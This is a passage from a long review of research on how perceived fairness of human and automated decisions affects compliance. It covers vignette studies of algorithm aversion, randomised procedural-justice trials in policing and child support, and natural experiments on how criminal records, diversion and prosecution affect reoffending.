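If fairness affects obedience, it matters whether people think machines are less fair than humans. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to prefer a human's judgement to a computer's even when the computer does as well or better.

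Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) report an online experiment on policing in *Artificial fairness?*. They ran it a few months after England had used an algorithm to set school-leaving exam grades during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down almost 40 per cent of results, and the government withdrew the algorithm's grades after a public outcry. Participants read about a police operation, and the researchers varied whether an officer or an algorithm had made the decision, whether crime then fell or stayed the same, and the kind of operation.

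Participants considered the same decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm had made it. But those who read about a successful use of an algorithm trusted the decision more, and this was associated with more support for police use of algorithms in general. Dislike of algorithms may therefore weaken as people see them work, though a single online session cannot show how long such a change lasts.

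In the German experiment by Henning and Langenbach, participants rated both the outcome and the treatment of the applicant on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. Automated decisions scored 0.42 points lower than human ones overall. The gap appeared in all three cases: the asylum seeker's transfer, the daycare place and the master's course.

The gap is not universal. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions, including some on traffic control and university admissions. The type of task may explain part of the difference. Hobson and colleagues describe earlier work by Lee, in which people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts, but less fair at tasks that seemed to need human judgement. A tax agency does a mechanical task when it compares a return with an employer's wage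 records. Deciding whether a child lives with the person claiming her is closer to the kind of judgement people prefer to leave to a human.

### The effect of winning or losing

People also judge a decision by whether it went their way. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared this effect with that of knowing that an algorithm is biased. They told participants, who did small online tasks for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about a new algorithm that would decide which workers received the site's "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more.

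The researchers randomly told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them. They also showed each worker how often it made mistakes about different demographic groups. In some versions the error rates were nearly equal, and in others the algorithm was much less accurate for some groups. Afterwards the researchers explained that the scenario was hypothetical and the result random.

Both the result and the information about the algorithm's bias affected the ratings, but passing raised them more than an absence of bias did. People who passed under a heavily biased algorithm could therefore give it higher fairness ratings than people who failed gave an unbiased one. The result had less effect on workers with more education. If most users get a favourable result, they can give a biased system good ratings, so user feedback is a poor way to detect bias.

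Newer experiments show the same pattern. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested 929 people on four cases in which an AI system allocates something of value. They varied whether the person got a good or bad result and how much information people had about how the system worked. Whether the result was good or bad was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance of the decision and willingness to use the system.

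This seems to contradict the Chicago traffic court, where drivers who had got off were angry about the procedure. But those drivers had prepared a case, travelled to court and then missed their chance to speak. Participants in an online experiment read a few paragraphs and learn the result, so they have little procedure to judge and the result may stand out more. If that is the explanation, automated decisions are closer to the online experiment, because the procedure happens inside a computer and the person sees only the outcome. Outcomes also matter in ordinary policing. Thacher cites surveys in Milwaukee in which people's support for the police after a stop varied substantially with whether they got a ticket and whether the officers searched their car.

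In a real scoring system, the effect of perceived unfairness is hard to separate from the effect of the decision itself. Applicants who are refused a loan will tend to think the score unfair, and they will also be short of the money they applied for. If they then miss payments on other debts, researchers will find in a survey that people who felt wronged were more likely to default, even if the lack of money was the whole cause. Researchers therefore need to compare people who got the same result but disagree about how fair it was.

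### Explanations, human oversight and appeals

Explaining a refusal can change how fair it seems without changing the result. Henning and Langenbach compared five letters. The daycare letters all began by telling the mother that the city could not offer her a place. One stopped there. Another added only that the city allocates places under the applicable regulations. A third gave the actual criteria, such as the capacity of nearby centres. The other two also applied these criteria to her case, one explaining that the centres she had chosen were full and the other that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

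Compared with giving no reasons, giving reasons specific to the applicant's case raised fairness ratings by 1.1 to 1.2 points for automated decisions and by 0.7 to 0.8 points for human ones. The gap between human and automated decisions therefore shrank from about 0.6 points to about 0.2, and it almost disappeared in the university case. How a decision was explained affected ratings more than whether a human or a machine had made it.

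In the daycare case, people preferred the letter saying the centres were full to the one saying what the mother could have done differently. The second letter gives her more to act on, but it may also seem to blame her. Across all three cases, the two kinds of explanation did about equally well.

Even the sentence about applicable regulations, which contains no information about the case, raised ratings by 0.3 points for machines and 0.4 for humans. Writing about procedural justice, Thacher points out that a method of gaining people's compliance may amount to manipulation, and that measuring how well it works cannot settle whether it is legitimate. In Chicago, the police superintendent encouraged officers to explain street stops respectfully, which he called "selling" the stop, while the number of recorded stops roughly tripled in two years. An agency could similarly write better letters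 about automated decisions without correcting a faulty score.

Explanations do not always help. Esch and colleagues expected people to prefer a moderate amount of information about the system, because too little would seem secretive and too much would be confusing. Instead they found evidence that transparency had no overall effect. This is stronger than failing to find an effect, because their statistical method can show that the data fit better with no effect than with one. The effect of transparency did depend on the type of task. The German results may differ because people want to know why they were refused more than how the system works.

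Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 267 participants read about an automated decision on a loan for either a holiday or a home. The researchers varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human checked the algorithm's decisions, and whether the applicant could contest the result.

Explanations made people think the lender had given fairer information, and a right to contest the decision made them think the process was fairer. Higher ratings on either kind of fairness went with a higher overall rating. Whether the loan was for a holiday or a home made no detectable difference. Even with an appeal available, people could feel that applicants had little voice or influence over the result, so an appeal only partly replaces a hearing before the decision.

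Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight made decisions seem fairer. Some participants seemed to think that a human checker made the process less consistent and more open to bias. However, with 267 people spread over sixteen versions of the story, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Henning and Langenbach cite an experiment in which more human involvement did raise perceived fairness. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions, but that right may do less for their sense of fairness than for the accuracy of the decision.

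### From ratings to behaviour

Henning and Langenbach warn that people might stop complying if they think automated government is unfair. Their experiment did not measure compliance, but a rough calculation gives the size the effect would have if the survey correlations were causal.

The gap of 0.42 points between ratings of human and automated decisions is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. If 200 people in 1,000 would break a rule after a human decision, and the whole correlation of .10 between fairness and compliance is causal, replacing the human with a machine would produce about 13 more rule-breakers per 1,000. With the correlation of .06 from the longitudinal studies, the increase would be about 8.

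By the same reasoning, adding individual reasons to an unexplained automated decision would prevent about 37 people from breaking the rule. Explaining automated decisions would therefore improve compliance more than returning them to human officials.

The calculation could overestimate or underestimate the effect. The true effect is smaller if third factors explain most of the correlation. It may also be smaller because the correlations mostly describe people's general opinion of the police, which one decision may barely change. But it could be larger because the ratings come from people who read about a stranger, and someone who has lost her own refund may feel the unfairness far more strongly. An average also doesn't show whether a small group reacts with open defiance.

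Part of the difficulty is that these surveys relied on self-reports. In the European Social Survey, people described their own offending to an interviewer, and those who resent the authorities may be more or less willing to admit what they have done. Other surveys asked only what people intended to do. Walters and Bolger found no reliable difference between results for intentions and for behaviour, but this is only mildly reassuring because much of the behaviour is also self-reported.

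The vignette studies of machines are further from the behaviour that risk scores predict. Esch and colleagues asked whether people would use the AI system, but a taxpayer cannot choose whether the IRS scores her return. She does choose whether to answer the agency's letter, claim the credit again or file at all. Trials of police training, and experiments in which people can actually cheat or quit after a machine has judged them, come closer to measuring such choices.

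## Randomised trials of fairer treatment

Randomised trials avoid the problem that Nagin and Telep raised about surveys, because they assign the fairer treatment at random. In the trials described here, people dealt with a police officer, a judge or a case manager, and no computer made the decision.

In some trials, random assignment changed more than how people were treated. A driver who hears a politer script takes the same breath test as everyone else, but an offender who goes to a conference instead of a court also avoids a criminal record. If he stays out of trouble, either the fairness or the leniency could be the reason.

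### Roadside breath tests

*Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, describes a trial of a longer script for random breath tests in Queensland, Australia. These tests normally take about 20 seconds, and the officer says little beyond explaining how to blow into the device. The longer script included the four elements of procedural justice, and officers also talked about road deaths.

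The researchers randomly assigned 60 roadside operations to the script or to the usual routine. Police test 300 to 400 drivers at each operation, so roughly 20,000 drivers passed through. The effective sample is smaller than that because the researchers randomised operations rather than individual drivers, and a bad-tempered officer or a long queue affects every driver at the same checkpoint.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, lists statistically significant improvements in drivers' views of the police and of drink-driving, and in their satisfaction and compliance. But drivers reported their own compliance in a survey, and none of these measures records their later driving. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), in *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, adds that the researchers did not survey drivers' views before the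 encounter, so they could not check whether the two groups had started out alike.

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to replicate the result in Scotland but did not find the gains seen in Queensland. They measured the views of drivers whom police stopped during a road safety campaign over Christmas and New Year 2013/14, before and after officers in the experimental group were given a checklist of messages to include in routine stops and a leaflet to hand out.

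The two researchers later suggested several reasons in a presentation, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*. Trust in the police was already fairly high, which left less room for improvement. They also ran into problems with police culture and organisational justice, meaning how fairly a force treats its own officers. They concluded that it is hard to separate an intervention from the organisation that delivers it.

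Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, calls the trial an implementation failure. If officers did not carry out the new approach properly, the result shows that a checklist and a leaflet are a poor way to produce fair treatment, but not what effect fair treatment would have. Pósch reanalysed the data and found that the encounter affected drivers' views of police legitimacy through how fair they thought it was. That analysis relies on assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee, and it concerns legitimacy rather than offending.

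Pósch also ran online experiments with British and American participants. Fair treatment made the police and the law seem more legitimate because it gave people a greater sense of personal power. A stronger sense of belonging to the group did not explain the effect, which counts against Lind and Tyler's idea that people value fairness as a sign of their standing. The results fit somewhat better with Thibaut and Walker's emphasis on control.

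Much like the leaflet given to Scottish drivers, an audit notice may be polite, but its wording is the same for everyone and the taxpayer may not read it.

### Trained officers at crime hot spots

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tested a much more intensive treatment and measured crime as well as attitudes. They chose 120 crime hot spots (single residential blocks with a lot of recorded crime), 40 each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They matched 28 patrol officers in pairs by background and experience, then randomly assigned one from each pair to a five-day course in procedural justice and the other to half a day of training in hot-spot tactics. Each group then patrolled its own randomly chosen hot spots for nine months.

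The course changed how officers behaved. Observers rode along on 129 shifts without knowing which officers had taken it. They scored the trained officers about 0.4 standard deviations higher for procedural justice and saw less disrespect from them. The trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests.

Recorded crime incidents were 14 per cent lower at the trained officers' hot spots than at the others, after allowing for earlier crime. Calls from the public to the police were 9 per cent lower, but that difference could be due to chance. In the six months after the trial, incidents were still 10 per cent lower, but that could also be due to chance.

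An incident enters the data when an officer writes a report, so officers who make fewer arrests may also record less crime. Calls from the public do not depend on officers' reports, and they fell less than incidents did. But police made few arrests of any kind in Cambridge, and incidents there fell by more than the average for the three cities. This suggests that fewer arrests do not explain the whole difference, although the study had too few hot spots to compare cities reliably.

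The researchers also surveyed residents before and after the trial, aiming for seven per block. Residents' ratings of how fairly the police behaved rose by about 0.1 standard deviations more where the trained officers worked. Ratings of police legitimacy on the block fell by about the same amount, and ratings of legitimacy across the city rose by about the same amount. None of these differences was statistically significant, even on a one-sided test, which makes an improvement easier to detect.

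The officers behaved better and recorded crime fell, but perceived fairness and legitimacy, which link the two in Tyler's account, barely changed. Weisburd and colleagues state that their findings do not support his model.

A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in perceived fairness would prevent about 4 of 200 offenders from offending, a fall of 2 per cent. This rough calculation uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for automated decisions (200 offenders in 1,000 people and a fully causal correlation of .10). Because the survey was small, the true change in perceived fairness could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.25 standard deviations to a rise of 0.45. Even a rise of 0.45 would reduce offending by only about 9 per cent.

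The theory can still be defended, because the survey covered people who lived on the block, and many of them may never have met the officers. Those who did meet them, possibly including the likely offenders, could have changed their minds without this showing in the survey. Weisburd and colleagues suggest another reason. The trained officers supplied only about half to 60 per cent of the police time on their blocks, and untrained colleagues answered the remaining emergency calls.

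Where the trained officers worked, residents did become less likely to say that police harassed people (a difference of 0.47 standard deviations) or used too much force (0.34). People may therefore react more to mistreatment than to courtesy, which would give perceived *unfairness* a role that a general fairness rating misses. But this would not establish legitimacy as the link between fairer treatment and behaviour, and the trial cannot show that these perceptions caused the fall in crime. The trained officers were also told to build trust, while the others were told only to reduce crime, so the two groups may have used their time differently.

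### Parents who owe child support

Child support is closer to the tax example, because an agency is trying to collect money from people who often have little. *Testing a New Approach to Addressing Nonpayment of Child Support* (Skemer, 2023) reports a trial with 5,628 parents at six US agencies. All were so far behind on their payments that the agency was ready to refer them for civil contempt of court, which can end in jail. The trial randomly assigned some of them to a case manager trained in procedural justice, who tried to find out why they were not paying and to help. The others went through the usual contempt process.

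The parents with a case manager paid slightly less. Over the next year they paid 24.8 per cent of what they owed, compared with 27.1 per cent in the other group, and they paid an average of $1,156 each, compared with $1,315. Parents in both groups paid something in about a quarter of months.

The groups also differed in enforcement, as the agencies filed contempt proceedings against 80 per cent of the parents in the usual process but only 21 per cent of those with a case manager. Losing the threat of jail may have reduced payments while better treatment increased them. Alternatively, neither may have mattered much, because fewer than half of the parents had a formal job in the following year, and those who did earned little more than $11,000 on average. Parents who lack the money cannot pay, however fair they think the agency is, and the same is true of borrowers whose risk scores predict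 default.

In interviews, parents with a case manager described better treatment than parents without one, but they still had a low opinion of the child support programme. They felt that someone had listened to them, though not that the agency had taken their finances into account when it set what they owed. A more considerate process may do little for perceived fairness if people think the rule behind it is unfair.

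### Drink-drivers in Canberra

The Australian Reintegrative Shaming Experiments compared court with restorative conferences, where offenders discuss the offence with family, friends and others it affected. In *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism*, Tyler, Sherman and colleagues (2007) analysed the drink-driving experiment, which randomly assigned 900 drivers, most of them caught at roadblocks, to a conference or to court.

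The court cases almost always ended with a conviction, a fine, a suspended licence and the driver's name in the local newspaper. A driver who went to a conference brought five supporters and agreed to make amends, often by giving money to charity or working for a community organisation. The police dropped the charges, and he got no criminal record. Conferences therefore differed from court in how severe the punishment was and whether the driver was labelled a criminal, as well as in fairness.

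Drivers who attended conferences rated the procedure as fairer than drivers who went to court did, by about 0.8 standard deviations. This was the largest effect on perceived fairness in the trials described here. Two years later, the conference group also saw the law as more legitimate, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

About 10 per cent of the drivers in the analysis had another recorded offence in the first two years and about 8 per cent in the next two, with no significant difference between the conference and court groups in either period. The groups also did not differ in how often they said they had driven drunk, although those who had been to a conference said they were trying harder not to.

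A correlation in the same data looks much more favourable to the theory. Tyler and colleagues grouped the drivers by how legitimate they thought the law was at the two-year interview. Over the following two years, police rearrested 3.3 per cent of the group that thought the law most legitimate and 15.6 per cent of the group that thought it least legitimate. Drivers who had felt fairly treated at the start also tended to see the law as more legitimate two years later, but their initial fairness ratings did not significantly predict reoffending on their own.

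The trial did not randomly assign drivers' views of the law's legitimacy. A man who drinks heavily and sees nothing wrong with driving drunk may have little respect for the law and keep breaking it, whatever happened at his hearing. Some drivers had also been in trouble again before the second interview, which could have lowered their opinion of the law. Tyler and colleagues controlled for age, income and earlier offending, but acknowledge that they could not rule out every difference in disposition.

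The correlation can be reconciled with the trial's null result. In the statistical model, each extra point on the legitimacy scale roughly halves the odds of another arrest, but conferences raised legitimacy by only 0.23 points. If the whole association were causal, that would reduce reoffending from 8 per cent to about 7 per cent, or from 36 people to 31 in a group of 450. A trial of this size could not distinguish such a difference from chance. The null result therefore does not refute the theory, but it suggests that even a large gain in perceived fairness has little effect on reoffending.

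Tyler and colleagues blame the weak treatment. Drink-driving often has no obvious victim, so drivers felt little remorse, and some supporters agreed that none was needed. Some of the police officers who ran the conferences were also much more skilled than others. Tyler and colleagues expect better conferences to reduce reoffending, but this trial did not test that. They also report that reviews of restorative justice are less favourable when limited to true experiments, some of which suggest that conferences increase reoffending.

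### Arrests for domestic violence in Milwaukee

*Do Fair Procedures Matter?* (Paternoster, Bachman and colleagues, 1997) provides the best-known evidence that fair treatment by the police reduces later offending. Its data come from a randomised experiment, but the experiment did not randomly assign fair treatment.

In 1987 and 1988, Milwaukee police handled 1,200 minor domestic assaults by random assignment, giving suspects a warning, an arrest with about three hours in custody, or an arrest with about eleven. The experiment tested the severity of the police response. Over the long term, arrest led to more violence than a warning. Sherman, who ran the experiment, found that arrest deterred suspects who had a job or were married and made the others more violent. Because arrest was random within each of these groups, the finding is experimental evidence about arrest.

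The evidence on fairness comes from interviews with the arrested men in custody. Paternoster and colleagues gave each of 479 men a fairness score based on whether officers had listened to his side, whether he had expected the arrest, and whether officers had treated the two sides alike. Men with the highest score had a rate of later domestic violence reports about 40 per cent lower than men with the lowest score, and their chance of at least one further report within a year was 13 percentage points lower. Their rate was about as low as that of men whom the police had only warned.

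The 40 per cent figure comes from comparing the two ends of the scale. Across all the men, the link is weak, with a correlation of .08 in Walters and Bolger's review.

This result is also only a correlation among arrested men. For example, a suspect who is shouting when the police arrive gives them less chance to listen to him, and he may also be more likely to hit his partner again. Paternoster and colleagues controlled for earlier violence and several other factors, but they accept that something they did not measure could explain the result. They also doubt that the police can do much to change how fair a suspect thinks the police are. About a third of the arrested men did not answer enough questions to be included in the analysis.

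The score is a rough measure of fairness. A man who said that officers had listened to neither side counted as impartially treated. Expecting to be arrested counted as a sign of consistent treatment, though a man might have expected it only because he knew what he had done.

Defiance theory implies that the link between fairness and later violence should be stronger among men with weak social bonds, but the link was about the same whether or not a man had a job or a wife. With only 479 men and such crude measures of social bonds, the study could have missed a difference.

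### How far attitudes, crime and reoffending moved

| Trial | What chance decided | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | Script or usual breath test | Significant improvement | Self-reports only |
| Scotland | Checklist and leaflet, or usual stop | No gain | Not the main test |
| US hot spots | Trained or ordinary officers | Fairness and legitimacy unchanged; fewer complaints of harassment and force | Recorded incidents down 14%; calls from the public not significantly lower |
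| US child support | Trained case manager or contempt process | Better treatment reported in interviews | Share of debt due paid fell from 27.1% to 24.8% |
| Canberra | Conference or court | Fairness up 0.8 standard deviations; legitimacy up 0.3 after two years | No significant difference in reoffending |
| Milwaukee | Warning, short arrest or long arrest | Fairness measured only among arrested men | Arrest increased long-term violence |

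Attitudes changed most in Canberra, where people attended a meeting about their own case with people they knew. They changed less, or not at all, when the intervention was a checklist or when the survey asked neighbours who might never have met the officers. An agency that gives a taxpayer a proper hearing about her own case is closer to the Canberra trial than one that rewrites its automated letters, which is more like the Scottish trial.

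The evidence on crime comes from a single trial, and only one of its two measures shows a clear fall. The result is promising for the police, since fewer arrests did not lead to more crime. It is weak evidence about the effect of perceived fairness, because residents' ratings of fairness did not change.

Randomised trials have found no clear reduction in individual reoffending from fairer treatment. The favourable figures from Canberra and Milwaukee are both correlations. The Canberra trial could have missed a small effect, so fairer treatment probably reduces reoffending slightly or not at all. The child support trial had a much larger sample and found slightly worse results with fairer treatment, but the agencies had also removed most of the threat.

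All of these trials compare ordinary treatment with fairer treatment. None deliberately treated people unfairly, which no ethics committee would allow. If a wrongful accusation harms people more than a courteous officer helps them, the trials will underestimate how much perceived unfairness can affect behaviour.

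## Natural experiments on being marked by an authority

Courts sometimes come close to marking people as felons at random, which researchers could not do themselves. Two people accused of much the same thing may leave with different records because one appeared in court a week later or was assigned a stricter prosecutor. Researchers have used these chance differences to estimate how an official mark changes what people do afterwards.

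### Labels that judges choose to give

A Florida judge who puts someone on probation for a felony can either formally adjudicate them guilty or withhold adjudication. People whose adjudication is withheld keep their civil rights and can lawfully say they have never been convicted of a felony. *The Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) compared the two groups among 95,919 men and women. Those with the felony label were significantly more likely to receive a new conviction within two years. The gap was wider for women, white people and those who had reached 30 without a conviction, as labelling theorists would expect if a label does most harm to people for whom it is new.

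The judges, however, decided who got the label. Chiricos and colleagues controlled for characteristics of the offenders and their counties, but a judge notices things that are not in the file, such as whether a defendant's boss came to speak for him. If judges withhold the label from people they rightly expect to stay out of trouble, the labelled group will reoffend more even if the label has no effect.

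Smith and Paternoster, in *Formal Processing and Future Delinquency*, describe the same selection bias in research on teenagers referred to juvenile court. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, raise this doubt about the Florida estimate.

### Defendants on either side of a date

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel avoided the problem by studying two moments when courts in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, abruptly changed their use of diversion for first-time felony defendants. Diversion lets a defendant avoid a conviction. In Harris County, the defendant usually admits guilt and spends a few years under the same supervision as a convicted probationer. If he completes it, the judge must dismiss the charge.

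Texas changed its penal code for offences committed from 1 September 1994. Courts now had to sentence people convicted of minor drug and property felonies to probation before they could send them to prison, even if they had broken a diversion agreement. Prosecutors could no longer threaten such defendants with prison, so they offered diversion less often, and its use fell by 24 percentage points. The defendants who missed out typically got a felony conviction and probation. The change therefore altered people's records but left their supervision much the same.

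The second change, unlike the first, increased diversion. In November 2007, voters narrowly and unexpectedly rejected a plan for a new county jail. Some commentators blamed the courts for overcrowding, and diversion of low-risk defendants rose by 18 percentage points almost at once. Without diversion, these defendants would usually have been convicted and given a short jail sentence, though the difference in total time locked up disappeared within 19 weeks.

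Mueller-Smith and Schnepel compared defendants just before and just after each date, then divided the difference in later behaviour by the change in diversion. Suppose 24 more defendants in every 100 lose diversion and 7 more in every 100 are later reconvicted. If the lost diversion is the only cause, it raised the reconviction rate among those 24 by 7 ÷ 24, or about 29 percentage points.

Over ten years, diversion reduced the share of people with a new conviction by just over 30 percentage points in the 1994 group and by 26 points in the 2007 group, nearly halving it in both. The number of new convictions fell by about 75%. People with diversion also worked more, earning wages in about 20 of the next 40 quarters instead of 14.

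The evidence on jobs is stronger for 1994, when diversion raised total earnings over the decade by about $85,000. In the 2007 group, the gains in employment and earnings were large but could be due to chance. Employers had been able to search criminal histories online since 2004, and official background checks also reveal diversion agreements, so avoiding a conviction did less to hide a defendant's case from employers than it would have in 1994.

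Something else could have changed on the same dates, but defendants before and after had similar ages, ethnic backgrounds and misdemeanour records, and the number of cases did not jump. Other felony defendants, whose chances of diversion had not changed, behaved much the same in both periods.

Several details suggest that the felony record caused the harm. Repeat offenders, who already had one, gained nothing measurable from diversion. Most of the extra jobs were in industries that employ few people with convictions, such as finance, health care and retail. The benefit also kept growing for 20 years in the 1994 group, long after the supervision had ended.

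Diversion can also deter, because a defendant who breaks the agreement can be punished for the original offence. But Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found no difference between defendants on such agreements and defendants whose cases the court dismissed, which counts against deterrence as the main explanation. Prosecutors might also prefer revoking an agreement to bringing a new charge, which would lower reconvictions without any change in behaviour. However, people with diversion also had fewer jail bookings, and police usually book someone before a prosecutor decides whether to revoke or charge.

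### Defendants who draw a lenient official

In Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, the prosecutor who handles a case is assigned by chance. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021), in *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, studied 67,060 non-violent misdemeanour cases there, including petty theft, drug possession and motoring offences. Supervisors schedule prosecutors for courtroom duty based on availability, and the prosecutor on duty handles every case listed that day. Defendants cannot ask for a different one.

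Some prosecutors drop far more cases than others. For each defendant, Agan and colleagues measured the prosecutor's leniency by comparing her decisions about other defendants with those of her colleagues in the same court at about the same time. They then compared defendants who happened to get lenient prosecutors with those who got strict ones.

Dropping a case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, or 53 per cent, and the number of new complaints by 60 per cent. After six years, the difference in the chance was 36 percentage points.

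Massachusetts keeps a statewide record of every charge read out in court at a formal arraignment, and employers can sometimes see it. Most prosecuted defendants therefore acquired a criminal record, even though 73 per cent of their cases ended without a conviction. Among people with no earlier record, dropping the case cut the chance of a new complaint by 81 per cent. Among people who already had one, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether dropping the case raised or lowered that chance.

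The files included the prosecutor's name in only a third of cases, and less often when she had dropped the case. The missing names would distort the result if, for example, clerks tended to leave out the name when a defendant later stayed out of trouble. Agan and colleagues found no sign of that, and the estimate barely changed when they filled in likely names from the courtroom schedule.

Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, also used the chance assignment of judges to study felony defendants in Virginia. Courts there assign judges in several ways that have little to do with the defendant, such as having the clerk draw coloured stickers out of a can. About 55 per cent of the 183,381 cases ended in jail or prison, 30 per cent in a conviction without imprisonment and 15 per cent in dismissal.

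Humphries and colleagues studied the effect of conviction apart from imprisonment. Some judges convict more of their defendants than others but send the same share to jail or prison. If the judges' cases are alike, any later difference in their defendants' behaviour should come from the extra convictions.

Compared with dismissal, a conviction without imprisonment raised the chance of a new felony charge within a year by about 10 percentage points, an increase of two thirds. Over seven years, it raised the chance by about 24 points, or 48 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 2 to 20 points and 5 to 43 points respectively.

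In a simple comparison, convicted and dismissed defendants differ by only 1 point after seven years. Selection hid most of the effect here, whereas in Florida it may have exaggerated it. Humphries and colleagues suggest that many high-risk defendants may go free because witnesses are too frightened to testify against them, or too poor to take time off work to do so.

Going to jail or prison reduced new charges by about 10 percentage points in the first year, compared with being convicted and staying out, but many of the people sent there were locked up during that year. There was no sign of an effect after that. If people resented a harsh sentence, this might have led to more new charges in those later years, though deterrence could have cancelled out the increase.

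The design has a weakness, which Humphries and colleagues point out themselves. Suppose two judges each imprison 55 defendants in 100, but one dismisses 20 cases and the other only 10. The stricter judge's ten extra convictions may all be of people the other judge would have let go. But she may also imprison some of those people and spare others whom the other judge would have imprisoned, and then the comparison mixes the effect of a conviction with the effect of prison. A test of the data suggested that some such swaps occur, but the researchers argue that the swaps are unlikely to overturn their conclusion, partly because other studies find that prison has little lasting effect beyond that of a conviction. A second method that allows for swaps gave similar results, though the first-year estimates were smaller and less precise.

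Humphries and colleagues do not settle whether convictions lead to new charges through lost jobs and housing or through secondary sanctioning, in which prosecutors and judges treat people with a record more harshly (they call this ratcheting up). If officials get tougher at every stage, the effect should be larger for outcomes further along the process. The researchers find suggestive evidence of this, but the seven-year figures are uneven, with new charges up by 48 per cent, new convictions by 65 per cent and new sentences to jail or prison by 41 per cent. Court records alone cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers who also ask people about their own offending try to do so.

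### What an effect on borderline cases means

The Texas, Massachusetts and Virginia estimates apply to borderline defendants, whose outcome depended on the date or the official. Everyone else would have received the same decision either way, so the estimates don't measure how the decision affected them.

Suppose the strictest prosecutors in Boston would drop the cases of 150 out of 1,000 misdemeanour defendants, and the most lenient would drop the cases of 250. The 100 defendants whom only the lenient prosecutors would let go are close to the 10 per cent that Agan and colleagues estimate. By their figures, about 55 of those 100 would face a new complaint within two years if prosecuted, and about 26 if not. Lenient prosecutors would therefore prevent about 29 of the 1,000 defendants from facing a new complaint.

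These numbers help answer whether prosecutors should be somewhat more lenient, but they do not show what would happen if prosecutors dropped the other 750 cases, which may involve people who need a sharper warning or already have long records. The borderline defendants in Suffolk County were younger than average, more often women, and less likely to have a recent conviction, and many had a clean record to lose.

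The same limit applies when an agency moves the cutoff on a risk score. Evidence about people who score around 70 is a fair guide to the effect of raising an audit threshold from 70 to 75, but a poor guide to what would happen if the agency stopped auditing people who score 95.

Some evidence extends beyond borderline cases. After a new district attorney in Suffolk County introduced a general presumption against prosecuting these offences, Agan and colleagues found fewer new complaints in the following year. In Harris County, diversion appeared to help people at both high and low predicted risk of reoffending, with the largest gains among those at high risk. Young Black men with a misdemeanour record, whom a risk score would tend to rank as poor candidates for leniency, benefited most.

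### A manager's low opinion

An authority can also treat people as suspect without writing anything down. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied new cashiers in a French supermarket chain, some of whom were of North African or sub-Saharan African origin. They measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly someone links names from different groups with good or bad qualities. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days, more or less by chance, so the researchers could compare the same cashier's work under biased and unbiased managers.

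On days with a biased manager, minority cashiers were absent more often, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers' performance did not suffer in this way. Much of the evidence came from till and time records, so it did not depend on a biased manager's opinion of the work.

Biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers and asked less of them, and the cashiers responded by making less effort. The researchers' survey did not support resentment as the explanation, since minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or that they disliked working for those managers.

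Across all shifts, minority cashiers performed about as well as the others, and on days with unbiased managers they did better. A company looking only at the averages would see no sign of discrimination. As in Coate and Loury's model, low expectations changed how people worked, and this did not require anyone to feel wronged. Here, though, the effect appeared within a single shift.

### Null and contrary results

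If a criminal record itself harms people, clearing it should help them. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that people in Michigan who had a conviction set aside rarely offended again and soon earned more. But they had to stay out of trouble for years before they could apply, and only a small minority of those eligible had a record cleared, so those who did were probably already doing well.

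Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied several American policies that clear or hide old records. Some of these work automatically, which largely removes the problem that people who apply may differ from those who don't. On average, employment did not improve. This need not contradict the results from Harris County, because Mueller-Smith and Schnepel argue that diversion acts before a record does damage that may be irreversible, such as years of lost work experience.

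Trials of juvenile diversion are also less encouraging than the Texas figures. *A Meta-Analysis of Experimental Studies of Diversion Programs for Juvenile Offenders* (Schwalbe, Gearing and colleagues, 2012) pooled 28 studies and found no statistically significant reduction in reoffending overall, although family treatment programmes did reduce it. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) pooled 29 randomised trials and found that formally processing young people did not reduce later delinquency and, if anything, slightly increased it. Police had usually caught the teenagers in both arms of such trials, and a juvenile record is often less visible to employers than an adult felony, so diversion spared them less of a mark.

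Kamat, Norris and Pecenco (2024), whose results Humphries and colleagues describe, used a method that makes fewer assumptions about how judges behave. They found that misdemeanour convictions increase the number of later charges. For felony convictions, they could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

Punishment also sometimes reduces reoffending, as deterrence theorists expect. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers in Washington State whose blood alcohol was just above the legal limit with drivers just below it. Those above the limit, who faced the penalties for drink-driving, were up to 2 percentage points less likely to be caught driving drunk again. Dušek and Traxler, in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied speed cameras in the Czech Republic, where drivers get a ticket if their measured speed is above a set threshold. Drivers who got a ticket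 slowed down, and the change lasted.

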